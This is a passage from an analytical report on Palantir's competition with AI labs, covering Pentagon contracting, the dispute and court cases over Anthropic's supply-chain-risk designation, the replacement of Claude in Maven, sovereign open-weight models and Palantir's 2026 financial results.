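The August memo protects Palantir in another way. Wakeman (2026), in *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work*, reported that the memo orders agencies to find uses for Palantir's software but does not give the justifications required for buying without competition. Jamison (2026), in *Pentagon Memo Directs $244M Funding to Palantir Through 2027*, attributes the instruction to Feinberg. Even with a better product, a lab cannot win work that is not put out to bid. But this protection depends on the goodwill of particular officials, and their successors may see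 Palantir differently.

### What the labs sell to agencies

The ceiling on a government contract can be far higher than the amount the government commits to spend. OpenAI's first large Pentagon contract, announced in June 2025, had a ceiling of $200 million, but the department committed just under $2 million at the start. Anthropic, Google and xAI received agreements with the same ceiling a month later. Each ceiling was one-fiftieth of the ceiling on Palantir's Army contract. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic also began offering their chatbots to civilian agencies for $1, presumably hoping to charge more once people relied on them.

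OpenAI's models are also on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work, which Palantir does not control. The platform offers several labs' models but is a poor substitute for Palantir's software. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one official said that users could not build agents on the platform, connect it to their own programs or use it inside their email. The official pays for Claude at home and reported getting as much done with it in 20 minutes as in four hours on government systems.

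That is one person's estimate, but it suggests that the Pentagon often lacks a way to connect models to people's work. Palantir sells this. OpenAI's Frontier is meant to provide it too, so Palantir's lead could shrink if the military approves Frontier or something like it.

### What classified work requires

A company that wants to supply AI for classified work needs several things:

- The Defense Department must authorise the service for the sensitivity of the data. It grades cloud services by "impact level", and level 6 covers information classified up to Secret.
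- The software must run on approved computers. Mazol said the department cannot use commercial data centres to train a model on classified data, and called secure computing power one of its biggest challenges.
- The people who install and repair the software need security clearances, which can take many months to get.
- The software must connect to the databases, sensors and command systems that the military already uses.

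Palantir has its own level 6 authorisation, employs engineers with security clearances and has spent years connecting its software to military systems. It depends on cloud providers such as Amazon for much of its hosting.

Anthropic says it was the first frontier lab to put models on the government's classified networks, in June 2024, but it relied on other companies to reach many users there. In November 2024, Palantir, Anthropic and Amazon announced that Claude would run in Palantir's level 6 environment on Amazon's cloud. Anthropic later joined FedStart, a Palantir programme that lets other software companies work inside its approved environment instead of seeking every approval from scratch. Fortune reported that by March 2026 the Defense Department used Claude mainly through Palantir.

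OpenAI at first relied on Microsoft's government clouds to reach agencies with classified data. In February 2026 it made its own agreement to put models on the military's classified networks. OpenAI said it would run them only in the cloud and involve its own staff with security clearances. The main thing it still lacks is a connection to military systems, and for targeting, that connection runs largely through Maven.

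### What Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about

Anthropic's contracts barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or the mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to require "any lawful use" in its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February, according to Bot Mutiny's account of the court record in *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

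The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months to phase it out (Michigan Public, *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic*, 2026). Hegseth said he was labelling Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the formal decision came on 3 March. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, which made the deadline 2 September.

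OpenAI announced its agreement within hours of the blacklisting. Scientific American says OpenAI initially accepted the Pentagon's demand for flexibility, then hurriedly added limits on surveillance after its chief executive, Sam Altman, faced a backlash inside and outside the company. So the Pentagon was willing to accept some limits from a supplier. The two labs' terms may still have differed in wording, or in who decided which uses were allowed.

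The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and courts have so far ruled differently on each designation. In August a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising the department's views on AI. Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September.

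The Washington case turns on what counts as a supply chain risk. The 2018 law covers the risk that someone may "sabotage" a product, add an unwanted function or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation to disrupt its use. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas applied this to a supplier that openly builds limits into its product. The argument runs roughly as follows:

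1. Anthropic admits that it trains Claude not to perform certain tasks.
2. These restrictions had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked on more than one occasion.
3. Anthropic and the department had disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation that was under way.
4. The department could therefore reasonably fear that Anthropic would change Claude to block work that the department considered authorised and necessary.

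Anthropic also argued that the government was violating its right to free speech by punishing it for its views. Katsas replied that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation.

Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. In its petition, it argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). It also says that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The objection about motive seems serious, since words like "sabotage" suggest a hostile supplier, and Anthropic had told the department what its limits were. The department's practical worry is reasonable too, because a commander needs to know beforehand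 whether the software will work.

The court had not ruled on the petition by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects it to rehear the case because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. But a win for Anthropic might not bring Claude back to Maven, because the Pentagon could still buy other models even if a court cancelled the designation.

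### Taking Claude out of Maven

The designation covered Claude's use by contractors as well as by the department, so Palantir could not keep the model in Maven while it waited for the courts. The war with Iran had just begun, and US forces were reportedly still using Claude there after Trump's order (Ticong, 2026, *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban*). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, recalled a "whoa moment" when defence leaders realised how much they needed Anthropic (Ma, 2026, *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*).

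Palantir was not ready to switch from Anthropic's models immediately. On 12 March Karp said Palantir had built them into its products and would "probably" add other developers' models in future (Bloomberg's *Palantir Looks to Expand Beyond Anthropic After Pentagon Spat* (2026)). Palantir's commercial customers could already choose between several labs, so Karp was presumably talking about its classified work. Five days later Stanley said it would take more than a month even to start moving off the Anthropic products in use in Iran, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

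In the Onyx example, a customer could swap one lab's model for another's and keep the rest of the system. Swapping models in Maven takes more work because, on a classified network, the new model also needs authorisation and approved hosting, and somebody has to test whether it handles the same tasks well. The customer can use only the models available on that network, even if the software supports many others.

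By 10 September the department had moved about 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic. Michael told reporters that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago". The rest took longer, and the department missed its deadline because Claude was built into several systems (정, 2026, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*). In early October BBC News Mundo reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools (*El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, 2026).

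Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, said on 11 October that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude with no operational impact. He listed the replacements as models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, and open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Michael went further, saying that Maven's users much preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Anthropic's model and found xAI's Grok far faster than both.

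Neither man is neutral, since Sankar was defending Palantir's product and Michael had led the failed negotiations with Anthropic. Neither gave measurements, and the users may well have compared new versions of ChatGPT with an old version of Claude. Still, Maven kept running and its number of users doubled during the year, so the switch can't have been a disaster.

### Did the dispute weaken Palantir or help it?

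The dispute exposed a weakness in Palantir's position. Its most important military product relied on a lab whose contract terms Palantir did not write, and Palantir could not settle the dispute itself. "We are legitimately still in the middle of all this," Karp told Fortune in March. Palantir also could not fix the problem in software. It can decide which data Claude sees and which tools Claude may use, but if Anthropic has trained Claude to refuse a task, the Ontology can't make Claude do it.

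The government is a second source of risk because it can remove a supplier from Palantir's products at short notice. A customer might blame Palantir for the disruption in either case.

But Palantir apparently kept the Pentagon as a customer after losing a supplier, while Anthropic lost the Pentagon's business. This is good evidence that the software around the model has value of its own. Palantir's work also moved well before the rest of the department's, which fits the claim that its software makes switching models easier. The Pentagon may have given Maven priority during a war, though, so the timing alone doesn't show how much credit Palantir deserves.

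Other contractors can switch models too. Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reports that Lockheed Martin said at the time that it expected "minimal impacts" from the designation because no part of its work depended on a single supplier of language models. Every large contractor may soon have to offer the ability to change models, in which case Palantir could not charge much extra for it.

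Michael concluded that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on one model, whoever made it, and should always have several. This helps Palantir because if four developers' models can do the same job in Maven, no developer can easily raise its price or dictate terms. Palantir still depends on the labs as a group, but much less on any one of them. Sankar said the ability to choose and switch models was also driving Palantir's commercial growth, though he has an interest in saying so.

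The same reasoning could eventually count against Palantir. More than 100,000 people now use Maven, Palantir's targeting system, and an official who worries about relying on one model might also worry about relying on one supplier for targeting. For now, though, the Pentagon is giving Maven a permanent place and awarding Palantir work without competition.

The dispute also brought OpenAI closer to the military. Anthropic had reached the military largely through Palantir, but OpenAI has its own agreement for classified networks and can send its own cleared staff. Those staff will learn what commanders want, and Palantir can't stop OpenAI from offering it to commanders directly.

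OpenAI would find it hard to replace Maven because it would have to rebuild the connections to military systems and persuade commanders to change software they rely on in combat. New areas of work are probably easier to enter. Stanley said the Pentagon was already good at "tactical use cases" but had not joined up its supply chains, from procurement to the front. This is the Onyx problem on a much larger scale. Palantir's ammunition contract gives it a start there, but most of the work still seems open.

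The Pentagon could also do more of the work itself. It now has direct agreements with several labs, and Mazol wants Congress to pay for secure data centres that the government owns and contractors run. With approved computing power, models from several labs and good coding agents, the department could build some of the tools it now buys. That would take business from Palantir even if no lab bid against it.

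### Palantir still works with Anthropic

Anthropic is a weaker competitor than OpenAI in defence while the designation lasts. Outside defence, Palantir has kept Anthropic as a supplier. Sankar told the newsletter Stratechery that Palantir still works with both frontier labs, and said of the Anthropic partnership, "I don’t regret it" (Constantin (2026), in *Palantir CTO says he doesn’t regret working with Anthropic*).

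This fits a narrow reading of the ban. Anthropic said in March that its designation under the first of the two laws covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of military contracts and could not stop contractors from using it for other business. On that reading, Palantir can run Claude for an insurer but not for the Army.

Some contractors may prefer to be more careful. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to assess whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. The technology trade association CCIA warned that the ruling expands what can count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position (CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026)). If many companies dropped the products, Anthropic would lose non-military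 business, and Palantir could offer those companies another lab's model.

### Governments outside the United States

Palantir, Anthropic and OpenAI pose a similar problem for governments outside the United States, since all three are American companies subject to American orders. Public argument in Europe has focused more on Palantir, probably because it already runs important public systems there. In 2023, NHS England awarded a group led by Palantir a contract worth up to £330 million to connect health data. That same year, Germany's constitutional court struck down rules on police data analysis in the state of Hesse, where the police used Palantir's software.

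The Pentagon's experience suggests that a government that has organised its hospital or police data in Palantir's software would probably find the software harder to replace than a language model. But access to a model can disappear faster. When Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was withdrawn from Amazon's cloud in June, a European ministry whose AI agents depended on it would have had to find another model quickly, and Palantir's software could have helped it switch.

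## Can open models that customers control protect Palantir?

If the ministry had held its own copy of a model, Anthropic could not have taken it away. This is the simplest argument for what Palantir calls sovereign AI. Palantir wants customers to move some of the work they now send to Claude or GPT to open-weight models trained on the customers' own records, with Palantir's software around them. This protects Palantir fairly well against a lab that withdraws a model or raises its price, but much less against a lab or customer that builds a substitute for Palantir's software.

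### The Nvidia deal and the nine points

In June 2026 Palantir said it would customise Nemotron, Nvidia's family of open-weight models, for US government agencies. According to NVIDIA's *Open Models, Closed Environments*, agencies can run the models on machines cut off from outside networks, train them on their own data and own the resulting weights. Palantir's software controls which data the models may use. Nvidia gives Nemotron away, presumably because customers who run their own models need chips.

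On 30 June Palantir also posted nine points about AI sovereignty on X. The Next Web's *Palantir’s ‘AI sovereignty’ manifesto is a war on how AI makes money* quotes several of them, and the consultancy Artefact paraphrases all nine. The first five amount to this advice:

- Keep control of your AI, or others will make your choices for you.
- Don't hand over your data, because it holds both your present advantage and the material for your next one.
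- Don't mistake heavy token use for progress.
- Own the weights of any model trained on your work. Palantir's wording is "Controlling your weights is controlling your fate."
- Choose a system that lets you keep control and still build on what your staff know.

The other four points are about whom to trust. Palantir tells institutions to keep politics out of their choice of technology and to favour suppliers with a record of being right under pressure. This advice suits Palantir, an American company that some European governments were turning away from. The Next Web calls the post "a pitch dressed as a principle", though it thinks the core claim about data and weights is reasonable.

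Palantir followed the post in July with a white paper titled *Institutional Sovereignty in the Age of AI*. *How Institutions Make Their Decision Systems Digital, Sovereign, and Compounding*, which carries the same series title, describes Palantir's method in detail. It puts less emphasis on owning weights than the post does. Palantir tells customers to try other improvements before they train a model, and expects only a few workflows to need one. Here, Palantir most wants customers to own a record of their decisions and the outcomes, and to keep that record in the Ontology.

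### From a workflow to a trained model

Onyx could apply the method to its supply shortages roughly like this:

1. Onyx works out who decides what during a shortage, which systems are involved and what each person may change. It then builds all this into its Ontology.
2. Staff use the software to handle real shortages. Palantir insists on this step because a system that nobody relies on produces records that mean little.
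3. The software records what the AI did, whether the analyst accepted, changed or rejected its plan, and what happened to the deliveries afterwards.
4. Onyx looks for patterns, such as analysts always holding back some stock for emergency wards. It throws out duplicates, cases decided under old policies and judgements it doesn't trust.
5. It turns the best cases into tests. These should predict something Onyx cares about, such as late orders. Palantir says ten trusted tests tied to real decisions can be worth more than thousands that measure something else.
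6. Onyx improves everything around the model, including the data it receives, its instructions and its tools, and compares the available models on the tests.
7. If a specific weakness remains, Onyx post-trains an open-weight model such as Nemotron. In the simplest form of post-training, software gives the model a past case along with the answer an expert approved, then adjusts the weights to make that answer more likely.
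8. Onyx runs the same tests on the trained model and a frontier model, and sends each kind of task to the cheapest one that is good enough.

The third step requires planning ahead, because Palantir's action log omits anything that happened before the customer turned it on. A company that wants training data next year should start recording now. Decisions by the company's own staff are a safer source of approved answers than the labs' models. Palantir mentions distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's answers, but the labs' terms restrict using their outputs to train competing models.

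Whether a model is "good enough" in the last step depends on what a mistake costs. In the invoice example, an attempt with Claude Sonnet cost $1.50. Suppose a post-trained model costs 95% less, or $0.075, but fails on three more tasks in every 100. Then:

Break-even cost of a failure = saving per task ÷ extra failure rate = $1.425 ÷ 0.03 = $47.50

If a failure costs less than $47.50 on average, the small model is the better choice. A disputed invoice might well cost less than that, but a plan that sends surgical masks to the wrong hospital would cost more.

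### The results Palantir cites

Palantir's chief revenue officer, Ryan Taylor, gave several examples on the 2 November third-quarter call, according to the transcript in 6ix's *Palantir Technologies (NASDAQ:PLTR) Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). The hospital case in the table comes from Palantir's paper.

| Customer | Reported result | Compared with | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| L3Harris, a defence contractor | A tuned open model beat a frontier model in under 48 hours and cut costs by 95%, in preliminary results | The frontier model L3Harris had been using | The task, the model's name, the number of cases, the size of the gain and what the costs include |
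| Nvidia | Its smallest model beat its largest "by a large gap" after post-training | Nvidia's own largest open model | The task, the scores and whether the largest model got the same training |
| McCarthy Building Companies | Post-trained Nemotron will save 30,000 hours a year on contract language | Presumably the current way of working | How McCarthy estimated the saving, and whether a frontier model would save as much |
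| A hospital system | A small tuned model nearly matched the accuracy of the existing one | An unnamed language model | A test on the hospital's normal mix of documents, and the full cost |

L3Harris's 95% is the most striking figure, but it is hard to interpret without knowing which model the company used before. In the invoice example, switching from Claude Sonnet to GPT-5 mini cut the cost of an attempt by 91% with no training, and the customer would still be buying from a lab. L3Harris says its tuned model also did better than the old one, which would be the more important result if true.

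The 95% probably refers to the cost of running the model. It may well leave out hardware, the staff who prepare the data and Palantir's own fee, which for many companies would outweigh the saving. Ramp's median customer spends $136 per employee a year on AI. A firm of 1,000 people spending at that rate would save about $129,000 if it cut its whole AI bill by 95%, roughly half the $250,000 assumed earlier for one engineer. Ramp's top 10% spend $7,300 per employee. At that rate the same firm would save $6.9 million, and the effort could easily be worthwhile.

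Nvidia's result is plausible, since a general model was not trained on how a particular company's staff make decisions. Nvidia says it can now retrain the small model in a couple of hours on a single GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI, whenever it has new data. But the small model beat another Nvidia model, and the comparison did not include Claude or GPT.

Nvidia is also Palantir's supplier, customer and sales partner, so it has several reasons to want the project to look good. *Nvidia and Palantir are selling a sovereign AI stack* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the two companies launched a supply-chain product in September that combines Foundry, the Ontology and Nemotron. Nvidia was the first customer and uses it for server racks with 1.3 million parts. According to *Palantir Foundry and cuOpt drive NVIDIA supply chain allocation* (Daws, 2026), the system uses cuOpt, Nvidia's optimisation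 software, to automate decisions about allocating hardware across factories around the world. As at Onyx, the language model is only part of the system.

McCarthy's 30,000 hours would be about 15 full-time jobs. Taylor said the company "will save" them, so this is a forecast.

### A closer look at the hospital

Palantir gives much more detail about the hospital, which receives referrals by fax from doctors outside its network. Staff enter tens of thousands of documents a day into the patient record system, including roughly 1,000 of these referrals. A new patient can wait nearly a week before the hospital reaches them about an appointment. People had already verified about 5,000 cases during routine quality checks. Palantir trained a model with one billion parameters, tiny by current standards, on some of these cases and tested it on others.

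| | Small tuned model | Existing language model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90.8% | 91.4% |
| Share of referrals found | 97.2% | 91.2% |
| Referrals missed | 16 | 50 |
| Other documents mistaken for referrals | 55 | 17 |

The small model was about as accurate overall but made different mistakes. It looks better at first, because a missed referral is clearly the worse mistake for a patient waiting to see a specialist.

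However, the percentages imply that nearly three-quarters of the roughly 775 documents in Palantir's test were referrals, while referrals are a small minority of the documents the hospital handles each day. In the test, the small model mistook about 26% of the non-referrals for referrals, compared with 8% for the existing model. If 20,000 documents arrived in a day, including 1,000 referrals, and the error rates stayed the same, the small model would miss 28 referrals instead of 88, but staff would have to sort through about 5,000 wrongly flagged documents instead of about 1,500.

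This estimate could be too high because the test may have contained unusually confusing documents. Palantir acknowledges the trade-off and says that before using the model, the hospital still has to decide which error is safer and agree on the threshold and the examples of non-referrals.

The project cut total token use by about 46% and output tokens by about 99%. Much of the reduction came from asking for a simple classification instead of an explanation, and from dropping a long set of written rules. The hospital could probably have saved some of those tokens by asking its existing model for shorter answers.

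### Which tasks still need a frontier model?

None of these results comes from an independent test. Scale AI's *Scale and NVIDIA Make Open Models Mission-Ready* (2026) reports that post-training made Nemotron safer with little computing power and no loss of general ability, but it isn't independent either, since Scale AI sells post-training and is an Nvidia partner. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* says national AI plans may depend on which uses need frontier AI and which need only "good enough" AI, a question that is often unresolved.

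Customers' spending is better evidence than vendors' reports. AT&T's target for open-source models would leave 30% to 40% of the work to other models, and the Pentagon replaced Claude in Maven with a mix of open and frontier models. Both organisations seem to want to use both kinds.

The hospital and McCarthy examples suggest that small models work best on narrow, repetitive tasks whose results experienced staff can check, such as sorting faxes and drafting subcontractor clauses. These tasks produce plenty of training examples. A post-trained model could probably read delivery dates in emails from Onyx's suppliers. But if a war closed a shipping route and Onyx had to redesign its whole supply plan, there would be few past cases to learn from, and a better general model would be worth paying for.

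Customers also have to repeat the comparison, because a tuned model stays the same until they retrain it, while the labs and the developers of open models keep releasing better ones. A company with good tests can run them on each new model and switch if the results justify it. The tests may well be worth more than the weights, then, and Palantir comes close to saying so in its own paper.

Artefact similarly thinks most organisations can get most of the benefit by renting frontier models through software that lets them switch, at a fraction of the cost of owning weights. This weakens Palantir's fourth point but not its business, because AIP already lets customers switch between rented models. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* advises buyers to widen their choices "without losing access to frontier capacity". AIP allows this too, except for models it does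 not offer, such as Claude Fable.

### Would cheap models help Palantir?

The Business Engineer's *The AI Wars for the Enterprise Vault* says Palantir "needs the model layer to become cheap." Palantir's software and language models are complements, meaning customers use them together, so a fall in the price of one tends to raise demand for the other. A company might pay $6 million a year for Palantir and $4 million for tokens. If interchangeable open models cut the token bill to $200,000, the company might spend some of the $3.8 million it saves on more of Palantir's software.

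How much Palantir gets depends on who else can supply that software. Anyone can download Nemotron, including Palantir's competitors and customers. Scale AI is already post-training it for a customer in the Defense Department. On the day of the third-quarter results, Karp said "The Sovereign AI moment is purpose-built for Palantir", but 24/7 Wall St.'s *Palantir CEO Karp bets on Sovereign AI* (2026) says the market is already crowded and Nvidia itself is pursuing it. A company building its own system could also use a free model instead of paying a lab. Cheap models would therefore weaken the labs' pricing power without necessarily strengthening Palantir's.

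Palantir's best answer is that the records are scarce, even if models are widely available. Nvidia said it could not have started post-training before building its workflows in Palantir's software. If that is typical, a competitor training a model for an existing Palantir customer would need the records in Palantir's system, so the customer might as well ask Palantir to train it. This argument is weaker for new customers, which could build their workflows in other software.

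If frontier models stay well ahead on hard tasks, the labs will keep their pricing power on those tasks, which may be the ones customers value most. Palantir could withstand that as long as the labs let it offer their models. The threat would be greater if a lab offered its best model only on its own platform. A hospital could still sort faxes with a small open model, but a manufacturer that wanted the strongest model for planning would have to use the lab's platform.

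Open models are most useful to Palantir in defence because they address the weakness that the Anthropic dispute exposed. The developer can't change or withdraw a downloaded model, and the Pentagon could train it to perform tasks it would otherwise refuse. That control also makes the customer responsible for the model's safety, including how it responds to harmful requests. Scale AI had to create new tests for some of the risks that open models pose to businesses because no public tests existed.

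Training on secret data is harder than Nvidia's announcement suggests, because the Pentagon can't use commercial data centres for it. Until agencies have more of their own machines, they may have to run Nemotron largely unmodified or train it only on unclassified material.

Open models also make Palantir and its customers more dependent on Nvidia. Artefact puts Nvidia's share of AI GPUs at around 85%. The labs need those chips too, so the dependence is hardly new, but a customer who controls a model's weights still has to buy hardware to run it.

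### Does Palantir replace one lock-in with another?

theCUBE Research proposes a simple test of sovereignty: could a customer copy the software and run it without the vendor? For the model, it says, the answer is increasingly yes, but for Palantir's operating layer it is no. Virtru says customers would solve a data sovereignty problem "by surrendering data sovereignty to Palantir". Virtru sells data-protection software, and its version goes too far, since customers can keep both their data and their weights. The harder thing to take away is the software that connects them.

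International Policy Digest points out that Palantir is not allowed to commercialise NHS England's data or use it to train AI models. It argues that the more important question is whether the NHS could leave "without severe institutional disruption". It doesn't show that the NHS couldn't, but the worry is reasonable. A hospital that schedules operations through Palantir's platform could give its patient records to a new supplier, but someone would have to rebuild the links between beds, surgeons and operating theatres, the rules on who may change a booking, and the connections to other systems. Owning a scheduling model's weights would not help much with that work.

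Palantir replies that the customer owns what matters, writing in its paper that the asset "belongs to the institution". On the second-quarter call, according to CX Today, Taylor said that companies want to own "the operational definition of the data, logic, actions, and security of their enterprise". The open data standards Palantir points to should also make the data easier to move.

This answer is good on data but weaker on software. A company may own the definition of "reallocate material" and still need Palantir's software to carry it out. Palantir's paper ends with five questions for judging sovereignty, which include whether an institution can replace a model without rebuilding its business context, but not whether it can replace Palantir. A diagram in the same paper lists frontier models, open weights, computing power and training frameworks as interchangeable inputs, and puts the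 Ontology in the part that the customer should keep.

Lock-in helps protect Palantir's shareholders, because customers who find it hard to leave are also hard for OpenAI or Anthropic to win. But buyers may apply Palantir's argument to Palantir itself before they sign. Virtru reports that French leaders said in June they would favour domestic providers, citing "new strategic dependencies in the digital sphere". A French intelligence service has dropped Palantir for a French competitor, according to The Next Web, and Germany's military has avoided the company.

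theCUBE Research describes what Palantir offers as US sovereignty. It warns foreign buyers about the CLOUD Act, an American law that lets US authorities demand data that American companies control, even when it is stored abroad. Running the software on disconnected machines should reduce that risk, but the customer would still need updates from an American supplier. SiliconANGLE argues that organisations can reasonably accept some risk of this kind as the price of something cheaper or easier to run, as long as they do so knowingly.

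AI could also make Palantir easier to leave, because the coding agents that help companies build their own systems would also help customers switch. A customer would still have to persuade its staff to change systems, but the switch might take months instead of years, and the customer could well use Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex for it.

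## Do Palantir's results and share price show damage from the labs?

Palantir's sales have not suffered so far, though they eventually would if customers were leaving for the labs' agents or using Claude Code to build their own systems. In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue was $2.313 billion, up 96% from a year earlier, its fastest growth since going public. But the value of the contracts it signed grew by only 6%, and much of next year's revenue has to come from those contracts.

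### The 2026 results

The table compares the third quarter of 2026 with the previous quarter and with the third quarter of 2025. The latest figures come from Palantir's results call on 2 November (Palantir, 2026), and the second-quarter figures come from StatementDog's transcript of the August call. For 2025, the customer count, retention and remaining deal value come from Webull's *Palantir (PLTR) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), and the contract values come from dividing the 2026 figures by Palantir's growth rates.

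| | Third quarter 2025 | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.18 billion | $1.935 billion | $2.313 billion |
| US commercial revenue | $397 million | $764 million | $984 million |
| US government revenue | $486 million | $809 million | $953 million |
| Total contract value signed | About $2.75 billion | $3.4 billion | $2.918 billion |
| US commercial contract value signed | About $1.32 billion | $2.132 billion | $1.463 billion |
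| Remaining deal value | $8.6 billion | $13.1 billion | $13.4 billion |
| US commercial customers | 530 | 653 | 686 |
| Net dollar retention | 134% | 157% | 165% |

Total contract value is all the money that contracts signed in a period could eventually bring in, most of it not yet earned. Remaining deal value is what Palantir has yet to earn from all its existing contracts. Net dollar retention compares what a group of customers pays now with what the same group paid a year earlier.

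US commercial revenue grew 148%, almost exactly as fast as in the second quarter, and overtook US government revenue for the first time. Companies are the customers the labs can reach most easily, so damage should appear first in commercial revenue. US government revenue growth rose from 90% to 96%.

Palantir doesn't seem to expect growth to stop suddenly either. It forecast about $2.65 billion in revenue for the fourth quarter, when analysts had expected $2.46 billion, according to Gerut (2026), in *Palantir’s revenue rises 96% to $2.3 billion*. It also raised its forecast for the whole of 2026 by about $380 million, to $8.53 billion. Only about $150 million of that increase came from third-quarter revenue exceeding its forecast, and the rest came from a higher forecast for the fourth quarter.

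Competition can also force a company to cut prices or hire more engineers for the same work, and either would lower its profit margin. Palantir's margins are higher than a company in a price war would normally have. Its adjusted operating margin, which leaves out pay in shares, was 62% in both quarters, while its adjusted gross margin slipped from 86% to 85%. Costs were 53% higher than a year earlier, but revenue grew much faster. Net income was $1.128 billion, or 49% of revenue.

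Palantir might have grown even faster without the labs. On the November call, analyst Gil Luria pointed out that about half of Anthropic's customers work with Anthropic directly, according to its prospectus. Some of them might otherwise have bought AIP, but others would probably never have thought of building agents if Claude had not made the idea popular. Palantir's results can't show which group is larger.

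### Why did new contracts grow so slowly?

Dividing contract value by revenue shows how quickly Palantir is replacing the work it completes:

Third quarter of 2025: $2.75 billion ÷ $1.18 billion ≈ 2.3

Third quarter of 2026: $2.918 billion ÷ $2.313 billion ≈ 1.3

Palantir signed contracts worth $2.30 for each dollar of revenue in 2025 and $1.30 in 2026. It was still signing more than it used up, but by a smaller margin. At the third quarter's pace, its remaining deal value would last about 1.4 years, down from 1.8 a year earlier.

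The slowdown was sharpest in the US commercial business. Growth in contract value there fell from 153% in the second quarter to 11% in the third, and the ratio of contract value to revenue fell from 3.3 to 1.5 over the year. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Palantir Q3 2026* (2026) told investors to watch the gap between contract value and revenue. That seems right, but there are two reasons not to read too much into one quarter.

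One is timing. The second quarter included a single three-year deal worth nearly $370 million, about 17% of the US commercial contract value Palantir signed that quarter. If the customer had signed a few weeks later, growth would have been about 109% in the second quarter and 39% in the third. The third quarter of 2025 was also hard to beat, because US commercial contract value had jumped by more than half from the quarter before.

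Longer periods smooth out some of this. Over the 12 months to September 2026, Palantir signed $6.114 billion of US commercial contracts, 62% more than in the previous 12 months. That is much better than 11%, but the same measure was growing at 117% in June, so the timing of a few signings doesn't fully explain the slowdown.

Contract length also affects contract value. A customer paying $20 million a year adds $60 million if it signs for three years but $20 million if it signs for one, although Palantir's revenue over the next 12 months is the same. Palantir said several of its third-quarter deals worth $10 million or more were shorter than usual because customers were in a hurry to start using its first sovereign AI products.

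The August call gives a rough idea of how large this effect can be. Total contract value rose 49% in the second quarter, but 129% after Palantir adjusted for contract length, which implies that the average contract was about a third shorter than a year before. Palantir gave no adjusted figure on the November call. If contracts had shortened by the same proportion in the third quarter, adjusted contract value would have grown about 63% instead of 6%. Shorter contracts would explain the whole gap with revenue growth only if the average contract were almost half as long as in 2025.

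Palantir expects customers who signed short contracts to come back for longer and larger ones. Karp described customers who now try the product, deploy it quickly on a short contract and then expand, which fits the pilots that turned into contracts worth tens of millions of dollars a year. But customers may also be keeping their options open while AI changes so fast, which would be worse for Palantir. When a one-year contract ends, a manufacturer can compare AIP with whatever OpenAI sells by then, or with what its own programmers can build. Short contracts in 2026 are consistent with both explanations, and only the renewals in 2027 will show which is right.

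The labs are unlikely to be the main cause of the slowdown, because Palantir's government business slowed too. Subtracting commercial contracts from the total leaves roughly $1.27 billion of government contracts in the third quarter of 2026, about 5% less than a year earlier. Anthropic was excluded from military work for most of that year, and OpenAI was only starting to establish itself there. Governments sign large contracts at irregular intervals, so the fall may mean very little. Commercial contract value outside the United States roughly doubled, though from a small base.

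### Customers, retention and growth abroad

US commercial revenue grew mainly because existing customers spent more. The number of customers rose 29% in a year, while quarterly revenue per customer rose about 91%, from $750,000 to $1.43 million. Together, these increases account for the 148% revenue growth.

Palantir's customer growth has slowed from 65% in the third quarter of 2025 to 35% in the second quarter of 2026. It gained about 44 US commercial customers in the earlier quarter and 33 in the later one. If companies were choosing a lab instead of Palantir, slower customer growth would be an early sign, because a company that has never bought Foundry doesn't have to replace it.

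But Palantir was already adding fewer customers than analysts expected before the labs launched their platforms and services businesses. In December 2025, analysts expected it to finish the year with 982 customers of all kinds (Mohanty and Panda, 2025), but it finished with 954.

Karp says Palantir has more willing buyers than it can serve. "We don't need the people who aren't convinced," he told Luria. If so, Palantir could lose some buyers to a lab without losing revenue until it caught up with demand, because its engineers would be busy anyway. But a supplier with a queue of buyers should also be able to insist on long contracts, and Palantir's are getting shorter. Palantir may prefer short contracts if it expects to charge much more on renewal, but the shift is still not easy to reconcile with Karp's claim.

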